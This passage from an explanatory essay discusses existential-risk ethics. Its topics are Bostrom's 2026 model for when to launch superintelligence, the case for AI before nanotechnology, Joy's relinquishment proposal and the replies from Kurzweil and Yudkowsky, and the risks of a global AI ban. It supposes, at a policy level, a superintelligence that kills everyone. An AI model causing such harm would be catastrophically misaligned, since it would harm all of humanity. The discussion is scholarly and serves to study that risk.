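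Forethought also concedes that people may have much less power to improve the distant future than to prevent a catastrophe, and regards this as the best argument against its view. If the chance of survival is 80 percent and the future would be 10 percent as good as the best, survival still comes first when work on it removes a share of the danger more than 36 times as large as the share of the shortfall in quality that the same amount of work would remove. With a 95 percent chance of survival and a future only 5 percent as good as the best, that threshold rises to 361 times.

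The dispute with maxipok is partly about how large a loss counts as an existential disaster. Bostrom's definition includes futures that drastically curtail humanity's potential. If losing 90 percent of the possible value counts as drastic, a future worth 10 percent was never okay, and following maxipok already means avoiding it. Futures dominated by suffering fall under quality in this scheme. Their value would be below zero, so an empty universe would be better.

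### People who cannot wait

All this assumes that delay does little harm, but people die while they wait. Bostrom had raised this objection himself in 2002, with his example of a smooth transition that comes eighty years too late for people now alive. He called the question "a profound axiological problem", one about what is ultimately valuable, and left it unresolved.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway, and who thinks preventing a birth harms nobody. If people now alive would otherwise die at the usual age, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people. He thought this would be a great disaster but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so a charitable person might reasonably work on any of them.

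If advanced technology could keep existing people alive for thousands or billions of years, they have far more to lose from extinction and from dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom thought it unwarranted to put the chance of such long lives below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts fail. Someone who cares only about existing people must then balance speed against safety, while someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety when the two conflict.

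More than twenty years later he put numbers on that balance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumed that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which corresponds to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everybody, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

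(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence adds only twenty years, giving people 60 instead of 40, it falls to 33 percent.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the danger. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile for people now alive as long as it lowers their risk of being killed by superintelligence by more than it adds to their risk of dying from ordinary causes. The formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that they should wait about nine years and then accept a 19 percent chance of extinction.

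The reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* gives a very different date for the same case. The last row of the table adds a 0.1 percent chance each year that something other than AI ends humanity first.

| Whose lives count | Best wait | Chance that the launch kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 9 years | 19% |
| Everyone over the next billion years, with no other dangers | About 170 years | 1 in 100 million |
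| Everyone over the next billion years, with other dangers | About 38 years | 0.9% |

Two people who agree on all the facts, including how dangerous the machine is and how fast it is becoming safer, can therefore differ by more than a century on when to switch it on. The last row shows that even someone who cares only about the distant future should not wait indefinitely, because other disasters may strike in the meantime.

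Bostrom recommended moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected researchers to make the fastest progress on safety once they had the system itself to study. In his models, the best pause often lasted months or a few years, because the most useful tests would come early.

The surgery comparison leaves out who decides. A patient can weigh the operation and refuse it, but a company that launches a superintelligence imposes the risk on eight billion people, including healthy children with eighty years ahead of them and people who would not trade the life they have for a small chance of a very long one. Bostrom discussed how the old, sick and poor would gain most from an early launch, and he argued that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But the young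 would still bear a risk for other people's benefit, so a rise in average life expectancy does not show that imposing the risk is fair.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who was 58 and hoped to reach 65, read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he found "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic expected people to quote it loosely as support for speed, although its calculation sets aside most moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he did not endorse the viewpoint of existing people as the whole truth, but that it could be one party in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical views share the decision. In a note at the head of the paper, he explained that he had planned a second analysis, from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, but had put it off because of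 length.

The conflict between the interests of the living and the unborn would be much milder if doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom considered a case in which the rate of age-related decline was about to fall by 90 percent. Fewer people would then die during a fifty-year wait for safer AI than now die in ten years. Anyone who wants both groups to do well therefore has a reason to speed up medicine, even while slowing down AI.

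### AI before nanotechnology

That is one case of differential technological development, a general policy that Bostrom had named in 2002. He doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons.

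Bostrom and Yudkowsky both applied this to the two technologies they feared most and concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. Bostrom argued that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that a successful superintelligence could then help with everything else. It could quickly design defences against destructive replicators, which would shorten the period when attackers had the advantage. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He allowed one exception. If uploads were a safer route to superintelligence than AI, it might be better to develop nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

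Yudkowsky wrote that AI is the only one of these technologies that people can give a conscience. A Friendly AI might work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons. He also argued that cheap computing power makes it easier to build an AI, but not a Friendly one. With enough computing power, people who don't understand what they are doing could build an AI by trial and error. Since nanotechnology would produce extremely powerful computers, he thought it would make the later step to AI more dangerous.

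Suppose AI and nanotechnology each have a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity when people face them unaided, and a friendly superintelligence would reduce the danger from nanotechnology to 2 percent. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.98, or 78 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64 percent, and less if the resulting better computers make AI riskier. But hurrying to get AI first may make AI more dangerous. If haste raises its risk above about 35 percent, humanity would be more likely to survive if nanotechnology came first.

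The case for hurrying to build superintelligence was reasonable in 2001, when nanotechnology looked as near as AI did, but the expected nanotechnology has not arrived. Engineered diseases are a more pressing danger today, and hurrying is less useful against them, because less capable AI may help more people make them before any superintelligence exists to stop them. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists this among the reasons to keep any pause short.

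### Joy's relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy wanted people to stop before either technology arrived. He considered two alternatives and rejected both. Colonising space, he thought, would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of tiny machines that would destroy harmful replicators as an immune system destroys germs, but Joy feared that it might attack the living world by mistake. He therefore proposed relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

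Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had concluded that developing them would make it less safe, because they would be hard to invent but easy to copy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed. Joy acknowledged that inspecting commercial laboratories for forbidden work would be far harder than watching for nuclear tests, and would reduce people's privacy somewhat. He wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it. He also answered the argument from death in advance, saying that people should not pursue near immortality without considering how much it increases the risk of extinction.

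The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Still, most countries gave these weapons up, and nobody has used them in a major war since.

Kurzweil shared more of Joy's fears than readers might have expected, and said he had helped to cause them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected to the breadth of the proposal. He argued that nanotechnology results from thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so nobody can remove it and keep the rest of technology. He again quoted Kaczynski, who had written that modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computing and a rich economy. Kurzweil argued that a broad ban would deny treatment to millions of sick people and drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people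 would have a monopoly on it.

He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree never to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment, for example, and would make any other replicator get its instructions from a secure central computer. He took comfort from computer viruses because defences had kept up with them, and he put their damage at less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks. But those defences kept up because people survived each attack and could learn from it, which would be impossible after a replicator destroyed the biosphere.

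In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop these technologies altogether, and that even this would probably fail. Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia". If that is right, a ban would replace a risk of extinction with near-certain subjugation. Someone who gives weight to future lives would see little benefit in this if the regime lasted forever, but people alive today might well prefer subjugation to being killed.

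How much tyranny a ban requires depends on what inspectors have to find. They would have to watch every home to stop people from writing a dangerous program on a home computer, but not to stop them from building data centres that use as much electricity as a city, which are hard to hide. Developers of the leading AI models now rely on such data centres, so a ban would need less surveillance than Kurzweil supposed, at least until better methods let people do the same work on small machines.

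### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment impossible because humanity lacks the unity that Joy assumed when he wrote that "we" must give something up. Yudkowsky wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons as a test case before anyone tried to abandon computing progress, since nuclear weapons have few or no civilian uses. A ban by responsible countries would leave AI to the others, then to smaller groups, and eventually to a lone programmer in a basement. He also opposed legal regulation, because he doubted that any rule could both be clear enough for a court to check and guarantee a Friendly AI.

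He explained the appeal of relinquishment with an example. One policy has a 5 percent chance of avoiding danger entirely and a 95 percent chance of leaving a 90 percent risk. Another has a fixed risk of 20 percent. People who find every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer the first, although its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, more than four times as high. The first policy would be safer only if its chance of avoiding danger entirely exceeded about 78 percent.

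The arithmetic is correct, but it favours going ahead only because the example gives that course a low risk. If building superintelligence carried a 95 percent risk whoever did it, a ban with only a 5 percent chance of holding would lower the total risk to about 90 percent and would be worth trying. Yudkowsky has moved from the first case to the second. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay in which genetically enhanced people might learn to build it safely.

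Bostrom listed ways in which such a ban could backfire. Work might move to less cooperative states or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, making progress explosive when it ended. A temporary pause might also be extended repeatedly until it became permanent. He thought strict global enforcement might drift towards totalitarianism, while loose enforcement would leave development to whoever cheated. He objected least to a pause in which the leading developer used its own lead to take extra precautions, since that pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up.
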